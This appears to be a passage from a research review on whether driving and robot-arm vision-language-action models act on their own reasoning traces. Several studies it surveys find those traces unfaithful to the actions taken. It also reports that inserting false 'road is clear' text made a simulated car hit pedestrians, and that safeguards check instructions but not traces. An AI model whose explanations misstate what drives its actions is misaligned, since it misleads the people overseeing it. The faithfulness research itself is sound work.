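*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* reports a much worse match between traces and paths for two driving models. A language model picked out the traces that committed to going left or right, and the researchers checked which side the path ended on. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 cases and R1's in 59 of 121, about what chance would give. AutoVLA, a driving model that outputs its path as tokens, ended on the stated side in 187 of 202.

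These results are hard to reconcile with those of Mayumu and colleagues, who found that R1's nudges always matched its text. The likely cause is the shape of the road, since the description of the left-or-right comparison mentions no correction for it. In an example from Yu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 outputs text describing a nudge to the left around a trash bin. Because the lane bends right, the car's path ends 6.58 metres to the right of where the car was first pointing, which the endpoint test would count as a contradiction. Relative to the centre of the lane, though, the car moves from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matches the text.

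A nudge moves the vehicle sideways by a metre or two, while a bend in the road can shift the path's endpoint by much more. If most of Alpamayo's left and right statements described nudges, the road's shape would determine the result and the score would be near half. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart at the median, which suggests that its statements mostly described turns. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, so its text and path could match because both followed that instruction.

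### Better paths, same explanations

If a model's driving depends on its reasoning, one might expect the two to improve together. Foutter and colleagues tested this in Alpamayo by comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning. They gave both versions the same 200 samples from a public set of unusual driving scenes. An annotator judged whether the two reasoning traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the image. Separately, the team measured which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

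Steering improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the new reasoning, but it also improved when the annotator preferred the old reasoning and when neither trace fitted the scene. When the two versions produced similar traces, speed improved by similar amounts whether or not the reasoning fitted the scene. The older version did better only when the text had changed and both traces were wrong about the scene. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving weak and inconclusive, which seems right for 200 samples split into six categories.

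They suggest that the policy may have learned to act without relying on its reasoning text. That would explain the pattern, but the unchanged traces fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that training improved how the decoder carries out a sentence without changing the sentence. "Slow down for the red light", for example, is compatible with both smooth braking and braking too late. The simpler explanation has more trouble with the cases where the path improved as the reasoning got worse.

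### Watching the gripper

On a robot arm, the comparison can be more direct, because the fingers either close or open. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, ran DeepThinkVLA through 1,509 LIBERO-Plus episodes. They searched its traces for words about grasping and releasing, and found an intent to do one or the other in 81% of them. For each of those traces, they compared the gap between the fingers before the trace with the gap during the next ten steps. They counted a change of more than two millimetres as movement.

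The fingers moved as stated after 9.0% of these intents and the opposite way after 14.9%. They did not detectably move after the remaining 76.1%.

The text may refer to a later moment. A sentence about grasping the bowl can be correct while the arm is still crossing the table, and the fingers should stay open until the arm arrives. This probably accounts for much of the 76.1%. The shortest LIBERO-Plus tasks allow 220 steps, or 22 chunks of ten, and moving one object requires the fingers to close once and open once. Even a robot that always followed its text would therefore keep its fingers still in most chunks. The word search may also have caught sentences about a grasp that was already complete, when the fingers should stay still.

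The reply is weaker for chunks in which the fingers did move. DeepThinkVLA writes a new trace for every chunk, so the text just before a movement could have described it. Yet only 37.5% of the movements went in the stated direction. The mismatches are concentrated in releases. When the text stated an intent to release, the fingers opened in 8.7% of chunks and closed in 23.7%. Some of those traces may have named the release as the last step of a plan that begins with a grasp, in which case closing was correct. Karnik and colleagues did not try a longer window, which would have shown how often the stated movement came later.

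Another possible explanation for the releases is that the text describes steps the arm has not yet completed. In one of the paper's examples, DeepThinkVLA's trace describes holding a moka pot and being about to put it on the stove, while the gripper is empty and hovering above the pot. The gripper should close at that moment. A model judge rated only 69.3% of the policy's claims about whether it was holding something as correct, compared with 94.4% of its claims about which object was which. Karnik and colleagues built their dataset from scenes where repeated traces contradicted each other, so these error rates may be higher than in normal use. But the robot completed 79% of its tasks in the same episodes that produced the finger measurements, so its fingers must have been right much more often than its text about them.

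That is a serious fault in an explanation, but it does not show that the text has no effect. Trinh and colleagues changed the robot's behavior by replacing DeepThinkVLA's traces. A policy can respond to its text in ways that have little to do with what the words mean. Agreement scores also can't settle whether the text affects Alpamayo 1.5, for which even the experiments conflict. Nguyen and colleagues found that the text strongly influenced the path, while *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no influence that it could measure.

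### How far to trust a model as judge

Most of these studies use language models to read the reasoning traces, so their results depend on how well the models judge. The usual measure of this is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

For the CARLA traces, one person labelled 200 samples independently, and the three-model vote matched those labels almost perfectly, with kappas between 0.95 and 1. But the task was easy, because the models were given what was on the road and only had to identify what the text stated.

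Foutter and colleagues gave their judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a harder task, which was to make their five consistency checks using a camera image, a plot of the path and a speed chart. Four people made the same checks on 100 traces. The table compares Gemini's answers with the majority answer of the four people, leaving out ties.

| Check | Gemini agreed with the majority | Kappa, Gemini and majority | Average kappa between two people |
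|---|---|---|---|
| Description fits the image | 78 of 90 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Justification follows from the scene | 79 of 91 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Decision follows from the justification | 90 of 95 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Path carries out the decision | 83 of 94 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Path carries out the justification | 83 of 94 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The comparison favours Gemini, which seems to beat the humans on most rows. A majority vote cancels out individual slips, and dropping the ties removes the hardest cases. Compared with each person separately, Gemini was about as consistent as another person would be, except on whether the justification follows from the scene, where its average kappa was 0.39. The low human scores matter more, because if people cannot agree on what counts as a correct description, a model's judgement can be little more than one reasonable opinion. One annotator hardly agreed with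 the other three on whether a description fits the image, with kappas of about 0.26.

Karnik and colleagues checked their judge against another model instead of people. Claude Opus 5 accepted 75.9% of Alpamayo 1.5's traces, while GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 67.8% of those from a random subset of 100 scenes. Part of that gap may come from the different samples.

Judging whether a path matches the movement a sentence describes is harder still, because a list of coordinates does not show where the lane goes. Yu and colleagues tested four model judges on their 100 acceptable traces, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed mismatches and false alarms. The judges scored between 0.56 and 0.62 with coordinates alone, and between 0.65 and 0.82 when also given the car's position relative to its lane. A small model with four billion parameters scored higher with the lane data than Claude Opus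 5.5 did without it.

A model's errors in checking traces can be large enough to change a study's main result. People found 26 mismatches among the 100 pairs. Given only coordinates, the small model reported 50, and Opus 5.5 reported 33, including 15 false alarms. With the lane data, Opus 5.5 reported 25, including 4 false alarms.

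## Changing the reasoning text and watching the robot

Unlike ordinary driving records, edits to the reasoning text can distinguish policy A, whose braking depends mostly on the camera image, from policy B, whose braking depends on the text. Foutter and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness in terms of such edits. Several teams have now made them in driving models and robot arms, though with only a few of the possible replacement texts.

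### Replacing a trace step by step

1. The experimenters run the policy and save the image, the instruction, the reasoning trace and the action.
2. They write a replacement trace in the style and length the policy normally produces.
3. They run the policy again with the same image, instruction and random numbers, but insert the replacement where the policy would have generated its own text.
4. They compare the new action with the old one.

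In Alpamayo, the third step takes some care because the path decoder uses the language model's stored vectors for the trace, not the words themselves. Nguyen and colleagues run the language model over the replacement trace one token at a time, so that it stores the same vectors as if it had generated those words itself. The camera features are unchanged.

An open-loop experiment only compares two predicted actions. In a closed-loop experiment, the robot carries out the new action, the camera records the result, and the experimenters replace the next reasoning trace too, so small differences can add up.

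Inserting text can change a network's output for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning. A duplicated marker or slightly different tokenization may be enough. The most important control is therefore to reinsert the policy's own trace by the same procedure, which should change nothing. When Nguyen and colleagues did this, both Alpamayo models produced exactly the same path, and ORION's path moved by less than two millimetres at three seconds.

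A policy may also react to wording rather than meaning. To allow for this, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* subtracts from each result the shift caused by paraphrasing the original trace. Other teams insert shuffled words or nonsense, or leave the trace empty. Correcting the trace should also change behaviour in the way the correction states, which Karnik and colleagues call actionability.

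The method comes from 2023 experiments on language models. Lanham and colleagues cut the models' reasoning short or planted mistakes in it to see whether the answer changed, as Nguyen and colleagues recount. According to *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, later researchers cautioned that no single test of this kind settles whether reasoning is faithful.

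### The word that slows ORION down

Nguyen and colleagues replaced all three of ORION's answers as it drove on an empty city street in CARLA. The first replacements described a pedestrian, an animal or a red light, and each ended with an instruction to slow down and stop, but ORION sped up.

They then took a text that ORION itself had generated while braking and inserted it at every step. This did slow the car, even though the text describes a clear road and recommends keeping speed.

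| Inserted text | Change in predicted distance over 3 s (m) | Average speed in closed loop (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| ORION's own text | 0.00 | 6.45 |
| Pedestrian ahead, stop | +0.19 | 8.17 |
| Red light ahead, stop | +0.22 | 8.18 |
| Recorded braking text | −0.43 | 5.43 |
| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 | 5.41 |
| "depicts", three times per answer | +0.23 | 8.18 |
| "depicts", 150 times per answer | −3.72 | 3.53 |

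Shuffling the words of the braking text made almost no difference. The word "depicts", which appears in all of ORION's texts on this street, shortened the predicted path by 0.82 metres when repeated to the length of the braking text, nearly twice as much as the original text did. Three repetitions sped the car up about as much as the warning about the pedestrian did. Length seems to matter a good deal, but not in a regular way, since fifty repetitions shortened the path by only 0.09 metres.

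When the team replaced the braking text piece by piece, the opening description, with its stock remarks about weather and road surface, was the part that mattered at many steps. Changing the objects or the driving decision often had no effect.

Checking only whether the path moved would show that ORION's text influences its driving, but this wouldn't help anyone understand or correct the car. For example, if an operator added a pedestrian that the text had left out, the car would speed up. ORION's text and actions probably agree so often because the image shapes each of them separately.

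### Alpamayo 1.5 and the pedestrian who was not there

The same team inserted single sentences into Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning on the same empty street. A sentence about stopping for a pedestrian in the lane shortened the predicted path over the next two seconds by 0.35 metres on average, and one about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres. A sentence about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 metres. On a second, residential street, the two braking sentences each shortened the path by about 0.33 metres, and the accelerating sentence lengthened it by 0.23 metres.

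A third of a metre is small for a moving car, but the effect builds up in closed loop. After 5.9 seconds of text about a stationary car, Alpamayo 1.5 had travelled 20.1 metres less than in matched runs without the text, roughly a third of the route. Text about a pedestrian reduced the distance by 14.9 metres, with a wide 95% interval of 7.9 to 21.9. The accelerating sentence had no detectable effect in closed loop on this street, perhaps because the car was already going about as fast as it would go. On the residential street, where Alpamayo 1.5 had hallucinated obstacles and got stuck, with the same sentence it reached the end of the route in every trial.

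Alpamayo R1 reacted in the same directions but much less. The braking sentences shortened its path by only four and seven centimetres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to Alpamayo 1.5's extra reinforcement learning, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

They also tested what happens when text and image conflict over a danger, by placing an obstacle on the simulated road and repeatedly inserting text that described the road as clear. The car always stopped without that text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, the text had no effect. A large enough obstacle in the image can evidently override the text, though four trials per case give only a rough idea of how large it must be.

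Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits because CARLA's streets are unfamiliar to Alpamayo, but they expect the directions of the effects to hold on real roads.

### The same edits on real roads

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* provides a check, because it tested Alpamayo on 349 recorded driving events in the format the model was built for. The table shows the average distance, in metres, between the path each model produces with its own text and the path it produces with the edited text, after subtracting the shift caused by a paraphrase. The last column shows the shift caused by blanking the cameras. ORION's figures come from a different set of real recordings.

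| Model | Text removed | Decision rewritten | Decision taken from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |

ORION again responds more to the presence of text than to its content. Reversing its stated decision moved the path no further than a paraphrase did, although ORION's text and actions agree closely. AutoVLA follows a similar pattern, and its stated turns also usually matched its path.

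In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, removing the text moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did, while changing its meaning moved the path by half a metre or more. It seems that the decoder can usually reach the same path without the text, but that text contradicting this path still affects the output. Deleting the text therefore shows whether the policy needs it, but is a poor test of whether the text can influence the path.

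The paper presents its results as evidence that the reasoning text is weakly coupled to the path, since even the strongest edit moved Alpamayo 1.5's path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. That is a severe comparison, because a human driver would also stray further with their eyes shut than after deciding to pass a parked truck on the other side. Many of Alpamayo's stated manoeuvres are nudges of a metre or two, so the rewritten decisions, which shifted the end of the path by 2.1 metres, had about the effect that reversing a nudge should have.

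The distances have no sign, however, so they do not show whether the path moved the way the new text described. Karnik and colleagues give an example of a left turn in which it did. Alpamayo 1.5's own text called for accelerating because the light for straight-ahead traffic was green, but the arrow for the turning lane was yellow. With the text corrected to describe the arrow, the predicted path slowed towards a stop, and the error of the best of six sampled paths fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. This is a single chosen example, but it agrees with the CARLA results. It remains unexplained why *CausalDriveBench* detected no influence of the text on this model.

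### Erasing the object instead of the sentence

Text edits test whether the stated reason affects the movement, but not whether the object it names, such as a pedestrian or truck, affected the text. To test that, the same researchers used image-editing software to erase the named object, its shadow and its reflections from every camera frame. They prepared 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA, then had each model generate a new text and path.

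None of the new texts treated the erased object as still present, so the texts do depend on the objects they mention. The path did not always change with the text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed much the same. When the path did change, the experiment could not show whether the new text caused it, because the decoder also receives the edited image directly.

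### Swapped names on a tabletop

Experiments on robot arms usually test whether editing the reasoning trace changes which task the robot performs. Trinh and colleagues chose LIBERO-Goal because it is the suite in which language alone sets the goal. They replaced each object name with another from a list of 29, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They edited DeepThinkVLA's instruction, its trace or both, and ran 600 episodes per condition.

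| Instruction | Reasoning trace | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3 |
| Correct | The policy's own, with names swapped | 76.5 |
| Names swapped | Generated from the swapped instruction | 11.5 |
| Names swapped | Generated from the correct instruction | 59.3 |

In the test reported in the last row, the policy first generated a trace at every query from the correct instruction and the current image. The experimenters then gave it that trace with the wrong instruction and had it compute the movement, so only the trace named the right goal. Success rose from 11.5% to 59.3%, and all ten tasks improved, by between 10 and 87 percentage points. If the trace had only restated what was in the image, the replacement would have made no difference.

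Before running this condition, the team registered a prediction that a correct trace would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but success was 38.0 points below normal. The prediction rested on the hypothesis that the trace, rather than the instruction, determines which object the arm goes for. That hypothesis failed by the team's own criteria, since both texts affect the arm. Some of the shortfall may also come from the two texts contradicting each other.

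A lower success rate does not show what the arm did instead. Trinh and colleagues inspected five episodes of the stove task in which the instruction was correct but the trace was wrong. In two, the trace named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the arm handled it and did not turn on the stove. In the other three, the trace named a basket, a moka pot and some milk, none of which were there, and the arm still turned on the stove. Five episodes prove little, but they suggest that a wrong name does the most harm when the robot can find the named object.

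The own-text control is the weakest part of the design. Its insertion procedure duplicates the markers around the trace, and the team checked the effect at only one moment, when the first movement changed by up to 0.024, compared with 0.092 for its largest shift component. The effect on success over whole episodes is unknown. Duplication could explain part of the drop in success when names were swapped in the trace, but it cannot explain why a correct trace rescued the task, because extra markers contain no information about stoves or bowls.

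In an earlier round of runs, swapping names in the trace lowered scores by 19.3 points on the Goal suite, 6.2 on Spatial, 4.7 on Long and 3.2 on Object. The drop was generally larger on suites where the robot needs language more to identify its task.

### True, inverted and missing text

Karnik and colleagues also edited DeepThinkVLA's traces and found no detectable effect on success. They ran the same 100 episodes with eight versions of the trace, including a correct description of the scene, gibberish, and no trace at all. Four of the versions each inverted a single kind of claim, for example by changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding" or "grasp" to "release".

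| Reasoning trace | Success (%) | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86 | |
| Correct description | 89 | +3 (−2 to 8) |
| Grasp claims inverted | 87 | +1 (−4 to 6) |
| Object names changed | 87 | +1 (−5 to 7) |
| Positions inverted | 88 | +2 (−3 to 8) |
| Actions inverted | 91 | +5 (0 to 10) |
| Gibberish | 90 | +4 (−1 to 9) |
| No trace | 91 | +5 (0 to 10) |

The policy scored lowest in the table when it used its own reasoning. The differences are too small to show that the reasoning did harm, but it clearly was not essential, and the policy did no better with correct descriptions than with gibberish.

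The edits altered the robot's movements, and the gripper command differed from the original run in 19 to 27% of the edited chunks. But the amount of change had little to do with meaning, since gibberish changed the command in 22% of chunks and reversing "grasp" and "release" changed it in only 19%. Some of the change may come from drift, because an arm slightly off its original course reaches the object a moment earlier or later, and its gripper commands no longer line up with the first run. When the stated action was reversed, the gripper still approached its target to within 0.1 millimetres of the original distance on average.

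### Whether the two arm studies fit together

These results conflict less than they seem to. Karnik and colleagues always gave the robot a correct instruction, so their experiment could not test whether a reasoning trace can supply the right goal when the instruction is wrong. The two teams also seem to agree about the effect of garbled words. According to Karnik and colleagues, earlier work by Trinh's team found that DeepThinkVLA was sensitive to object names but not to the order of steps, spatial terms or garbled words.

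The two studies do disagree about how much wrong object names in the reasoning text hurt performance when the instruction is correct. The largest loss within Karnik and colleagues' interval is 5 points. Trinh and colleagues found a loss of 19.3 points on the Goal suite and an average loss of about 8 points across their four suites.

A sample with few Goal tasks would show a smaller loss, because language alone sets the goal only in LIBERO-Goal, but this does not explain the whole gap. The other three suites average a loss of 4.7 points, so Goal tasks would have to make up only about 2% of the 100 episodes to bring the expected loss down to 5. Karnik and colleagues do not state the mix for this test, but Goal tasks made up about a quarter of their main evaluation. Sampling error in both studies accounts for some of the gap, but not clearly all of it.

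The experiments also differ in other ways:

- **The network.** Karnik and colleagues used the version of DeepThinkVLA that had gone through reinforcement learning. Trinh and colleagues used a released version without identifying its training stage.
- **The edit.** Trinh and colleagues replaced every object name in the trace at every query. Karnik and colleagues left a chunk unedited if its trace contained no claim of the relevant kind.
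- **The tasks.** Trinh and colleagues used the standard LIBERO scenes, where the unedited policy almost always succeeds. Karnik and colleagues ran their main evaluation on LIBERO-Plus, whose disturbances cause failures that no trace could prevent.
- **The insertion.** The duplicated markers may have inflated Trinh and colleagues' losses. Yet the whole loss on the Object suite was only 3.2 points, which leaves little room for a large general cost.

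Running both edits on the same version of the network and the same tasks would settle the matter. The evidence so far suggests that DeepThinkVLA's trace works somewhat like a second copy of the instruction. Changing the object named in the trace can redirect the arm, especially when the scene allows several goals. No one has shown that the trace's statements about grasping or releasing affect the gripper.

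### Policies that stop early or lose their plan

Removing the text lowers success far more in another robot arm policy. In *CoTinyVLA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.9-billion-parameter network to write a plan at the start of each episode. Before every chunk of eight movements, it also writes a short note giving the current phase, the state of the gripper and the next movement. Replacing the plan with an empty or contradictory one lowered success by 40 to 45 points.

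Lee and colleagues conclude that the plan shapes the actions. But an empty plan contains no wrong goal, and the policy still had the instruction, which gave the right one. If an empty plan does about as much harm as a contradictory one, the policy may be failing because the input is unlike its training examples, which all had plans. The policy would then need a plan, but the plan's meaning would not steer the arm. A better test would be to supply a coherent plan for a different task in the same scene and see whether the robot performs that task.

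Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, a method for speeding up embodied chain of thought, removed the text gradually. They forced the policy to output an action Aᵢ after only the first i parts of its trace, then compared it with the action A that followed the complete trace:

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in the two actions. Duan and colleagues call it action faithfulness and count a larger distance as more faithful, because they expect an early action to be far from the final one if the remaining text matters.

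The distance was notably small when the policy wrote no reasoning, though it should have been largest there if the policy's actions depended mainly on the trace. Duan and colleagues suggest that the policy retained a tendency from OpenVLA, the network they started from, which had learned to act without writing anything. On this evidence, the policy could still go directly from image to movement after being trained to reason.

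A large distance would be harder to interpret, because half a trace is an unfamiliar input and might change the action regardless of what the missing half contained. The measure also cannot show whether the later text moved the action in the direction it describes.

### Corrections typed by a person

Zawalski and colleagues tested corrections on a physical robot, using three kinds of task that were hardest for their policy: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up something that was not yellow. Without help, the policy succeeded in 32% of attempts. When an operator could interrupt once per attempt to correct the reasoning trace, success rose to 80%.

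A person who tells the robot where the screwdriver is gives it information it lacked, so some improvement is unsurprising. For comparison, Zawalski and colleagues gave the same kind of help to OpenVLA without reasoning and to RT-2-X, a closed VLA with 55 billion parameters. Neither writes a trace, so ChatGPT added the correction to the instruction instead. Both improved less than the policy that reasons. A correction seems to work better in the trace than in the instruction, at least for a policy trained to write traces.

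The trial had no condition in which the operator typed something irrelevant or wrong, so it can't show how much of the 48-point jump came from the content of the correction and how much from interrupting at a well-chosen moment. Still, a jump that large is hard to explain if the policy ignores its text.

The content of the traces may explain why this policy responded to correction better than DeepThinkVLA did. Zawalski and colleagues' traces include positions and a direction of movement, which are close to the action, whereas DeepThinkVLA's traces stop at a subgoal.

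### Text that can correct a robot can also mislead it

Correcting the reasoning text works only if the robot's action depends on it, in which case wrong text can also change the action. Trinh and colleagues measured both effects in one policy. A correct reasoning trace recovered 47.8 points of success under a wrong instruction, and a wrong trace lowered success by 20.8 points under a correct one. They also point out that common safeguards, such as asking a user to confirm a command, check the instruction but not the trace.

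Nguyen and colleagues describe the same problem as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. Alpamayo 1.5's text influences its driving, so the text tells a reader something about why the car drives as it does, but errors in the text also affect the driving. ORION's path does not respond to the meaning of false statements about pedestrians, which largely protects it from them but also means that its text does not explain the path.

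Wrong text does not require anyone to tamper with the robot. Policies often generate it themselves, and operators make mistakes as well.

Designers want a policy to follow correct text and ignore incorrect text, but it can usually check the text only against the camera image. The image was enough when a stopped car filled Alpamayo 1.5's lane, and perhaps when DeepThinkVLA's trace mentioned milk that was not on the table. But people most need to correct a robot when it has misread the image, as when Zawalski and colleagues' policy labelled a hammer as a screwdriver. A policy that gave its own reading of the image priority over the text would ignore the operator's correction and pick up the hammer.

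## Tracing decisions and failures through modular policies

When a modular policy fails, an engineer can record what each module passes to the next, compare those outputs with the actual scene, and replace the module that seems to be at fault. Developers often cite this as a reason to build modular robots, but most support the claim with example runs rather than measurements.

### Two scores for every skill

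SayCan scores each skill for usefulness and for chance of success, and these scores can help a person trace a bad choice. If the robot starts doing something useless, a high usefulness score suggests the error came from the language model, while if it attempts something impossible, a high success score suggests the error came from the network that estimates success.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 requests. Three people judged whether each plan was right and whether the robot completed the task, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers later added skills for opening and closing a drawer and tried 21 more requests.

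| Setting | Correct plan (%) | Task completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen | 84 | 74 |
| Real kitchen | 81 | 60 |
| Drawer tasks | 100 | 33 |

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* attributes 65% of errors to the language model, which often ended long tasks too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. The other 35% came from wrong estimates of whether a skill would succeed. Neither group includes skills that fail after the planner has chosen them correctly, so the breakdown seems to cover only faulty plans. The paper's results table also covers execution. In the mock kitchen, faulty plans lowered the success rate by 16 points and faulty execution lowered it by another 10. In the real kitchen, with the same planner and skills, execution lowered it slightly more than planning did. A breakdown of failures by module therefore applies to the setting where it was measured, and engineers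 who move the robot have to count the failures again.

Every plan in the drawer tasks was correct, so the failures did not come from the planner. Ahn and colleagues attribute them to the skills that had to be carried out in sequence. But the plan does not show how a skill failed, since the step "open the drawer" is the same whether the hand missed the handle or lost its grip halfway.

In a variant of SayCan, the language model writes an explanation before it scores the skills. Asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, it wrote that it would bring the lime soda, and the robot then planned to fetch one. The explanation was in the prompt when the model scored the skills, so it could have influenced the choice. But the request was in the prompt too, and lime soda might have scored highest without the explanation. Ahn and colleagues found that explanations helped with requests containing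 "not" or "without", which the original SayCan handled badly, so the reasoning seems to be functional. To test whether it is faithful, someone would have to insert an explanation that names a different drink and see whether the scores change to match.

Ahn and colleagues describe SayCan's interpretability as clear and available in real time. They support this with runs that display the scores, but not with a trial in which people used the scores to find a fault.

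### Telling the planner what happened

SayCan's language model receives no feedback on whether a step worked. If a can slips out of the gripper, the model plans the next step as though the robot were still holding it. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by adding written feedback to the planner's prompt. A success detector reports whether the last skill worked, an object recogniser lists what is in view, and a person can answer questions. In one run, the experimenters made a purple block too heavy for the robot to lift. After the attempt failed and the planner received the hint "the purple block is too heavy", it proposed finding a lighter block.

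In 120 kitchen trials, some of which people disrupted on purpose, SayCan completed 30.8% of tasks. Adding text reports of whether each action had succeeded raised this to 48.7%, and adding object lists raised it to 60.4%. The language model had no camera, so it could detect a failed grasp only from the text. This makes the reports a much more reliable guide to its decisions than a trace written by a network that also sees the scene. A person supplied the object lists, so the 60.4% figure shows how the planner performs with accurate lists rather than with the output of a real object recogniser.

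Huang and colleagues sorted the failures by cause and found that the reports reduced planning errors but introduced other kinds. When the detector wrongly reported a failure, the robot repeated a step it had already finished, and when it wrongly reported a success, the planner continued as if the step had worked. Occasionally the planner proposed a skill for an object that was not in the scene, despite the feedback. A reader can easily catch this by comparing the proposal with the object list above it in the transcript, but cannot tell from the transcript why the planner made the proposal.

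### Programs as policies

A planner that chooses from a list of named skills cannot express "a bit to the right" unless someone has trained a skill for it. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead used a language model to write short Python programs that call routines for perception, such as finding an object by name, and for motion, such as moving the gripper to a position. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) later showed that Google's Gemini 2.0 could control robots in a similar way without training on robot actions.

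Given a request to move a drink can a bit to the right, the language model writes a program that moves the gripper towards the can until a check confirms that it has the can, closes the fingers, adds 0.1 metres to the gripper's position and lets go. A reader can see that "a bit" became 0.1 metres and change the number. If the program calls a function that does not exist yet, the language model writes that function too, and a reader can also inspect it. The robot executes only these lines of code, so every movement starts from one of them.

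The routines are harder to inspect than the program that calls them. Object detectors are usually neural networks, and a line that calls one shows what the network was told to find but not how it found it. *Beyond NL2Code (2026)*, a survey of models that write code from images and text, identifies the more general difficulty that code is made of discrete symbols, while physical movement is continuous, uncertain and dependent on calibration and contact. For example, a line that closes the gripper doesn't describe what happens if the can is wet.

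Liang and colleagues also show a robot that answers questions about itself. The robot was programmed to move until its detector found a banana. When asked why the robot had stopped, the language model wrote a line of code that made it answer, "I stopped moving because I saw a banana." The answer agrees with the program, but it is a fixed sentence that the model could have written from the earlier command alone. The robot could have given the same answer if the detector had misclassified a lemon as a banana or a motor had stalled. The program's stopping condition and a log of the detector's output would be better evidence of why the robot stopped than its own answer.

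### Two lines for catching a ball

The clearest case of a person reading a control program and improving it is a small one in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (Bosio and Mueller, October 2024). A simulated cup, which can move up, down and sideways, has to catch a ball attached to it by a string. A language model wrote roughly ten thousand programs, a simulator scored them, and the search put the best ones back into the prompt for the model to improve.

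The winning program is a series of if-statements about eight numbers, the positions and speeds of the cup and ball. Bosio and Mueller admit that it is hard to follow at first. Working through it, they found conditions that could never apply because the cup cannot travel that far, and they saw that the program mainly swings the ball with vertical strokes. When they watched the simulation, they noticed that the ball often hit the side of the cup, so they added two lines that lower the cup's target by 0.1 metres if the ball is more than 0.1 metres above the cup.

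The original and improved programs each ran from 10,000 random starting positions, and the improved one left far fewer balls uncaught after 15 seconds. This result appears as a chart, without the number of misses.

Bosio and Mueller found the fault by watching the ball, not by reading the code. Reading the code helped them repair the fault, because they could see which quantities the program used and write a condition in the same terms. They could not have added such a condition inside a neural network. But they are control engineers who designed the system, and they suggest studies with other users. Their program also received exact positions from the simulator, so it had no detector or learned skill that could hide a fault.

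### Who reads the code in ARCHITECT

In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (July 2026), Chen, Jain and colleagues apply the same idea to a real robot arm with cameras. Their system, ARCHITECT, instructs a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write a named routine for each part of a task and then a short main program that calls them. The prompt rules out long, flat lists of commands. While the robot works, the system records which routines ran and what they returned. After a failure, a person types a correction, and the language model uses the record to decide which lines to change. It also stores the lesson as a "skill", a short document with rules and example code that later programs can use.

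One correction was to keep lowering a pasta box until it touched the shelf. The resulting skill lowers the gripper by up to 25 centimetres, stops when the contact force reaches about five newtons, and only then opens the fingers. The change affects one stage of the task, and an engineer can check both numbers without retraining.

The corrections helped. With an expert correcting each of up to five attempts, the final programs succeeded in 65 of 80 runs across eight tasks. When a vision-language model wrote the corrections instead, the programs succeeded in 30 of 80. Chen and colleagues explain that a person can see at once when the gripper has released an object too high, but a model relying on camera images often cannot.

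In a separate study, six people corrected the robot as it placed a cup on a table, and the robot then had to place a box on a shelf. With the skills stored from the first task, it needed an average of 0.83 corrections per trial, compared with 4.67 without them. When no corrections were allowed, the robot placed the box using the skills stored from four of the six participants, but failed every time without stored skills. Both failures with stored skills were among the three participants who had made only one correction. Chen and colleagues suspect that when an unreliable grasp happens to work, nobody corrects it, so the robot stores no lesson.

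The participants watched the robot and typed remarks like "grasp the cup a little bit more to the left", and the language model worked out which code to edit, so they did not have to read a program. The study supports the claim that people can correct one part of a modular policy in ordinary words. It does not test whether they can find the faulty part by inspecting the code, because the language model in ARCHITECT does most of the reading.

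Results are mixed on whether a more detailed record helps a language model find faults. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that write programs for physical machines, describes a controlled study in which Claude Opus 5 revised robot programs for five simulated tasks. The revised programs succeeded in 52% of new trials when the model received a report on each skill, 36% with a more detailed report on each motion, and 25% with a single report on the whole episode.

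In one study, a smaller model tried again after 252 failures. With stock advice for the correct type of failure, it recovered in 85.3% of cases within five tries, compared with 86.1% with advice for a different type and 68.3% with no advice. The correct diagnosis apparently added nothing. But the advice came from a fixed list and contained no record of what the robot had done, so the study provides little evidence about the value of a detailed log.

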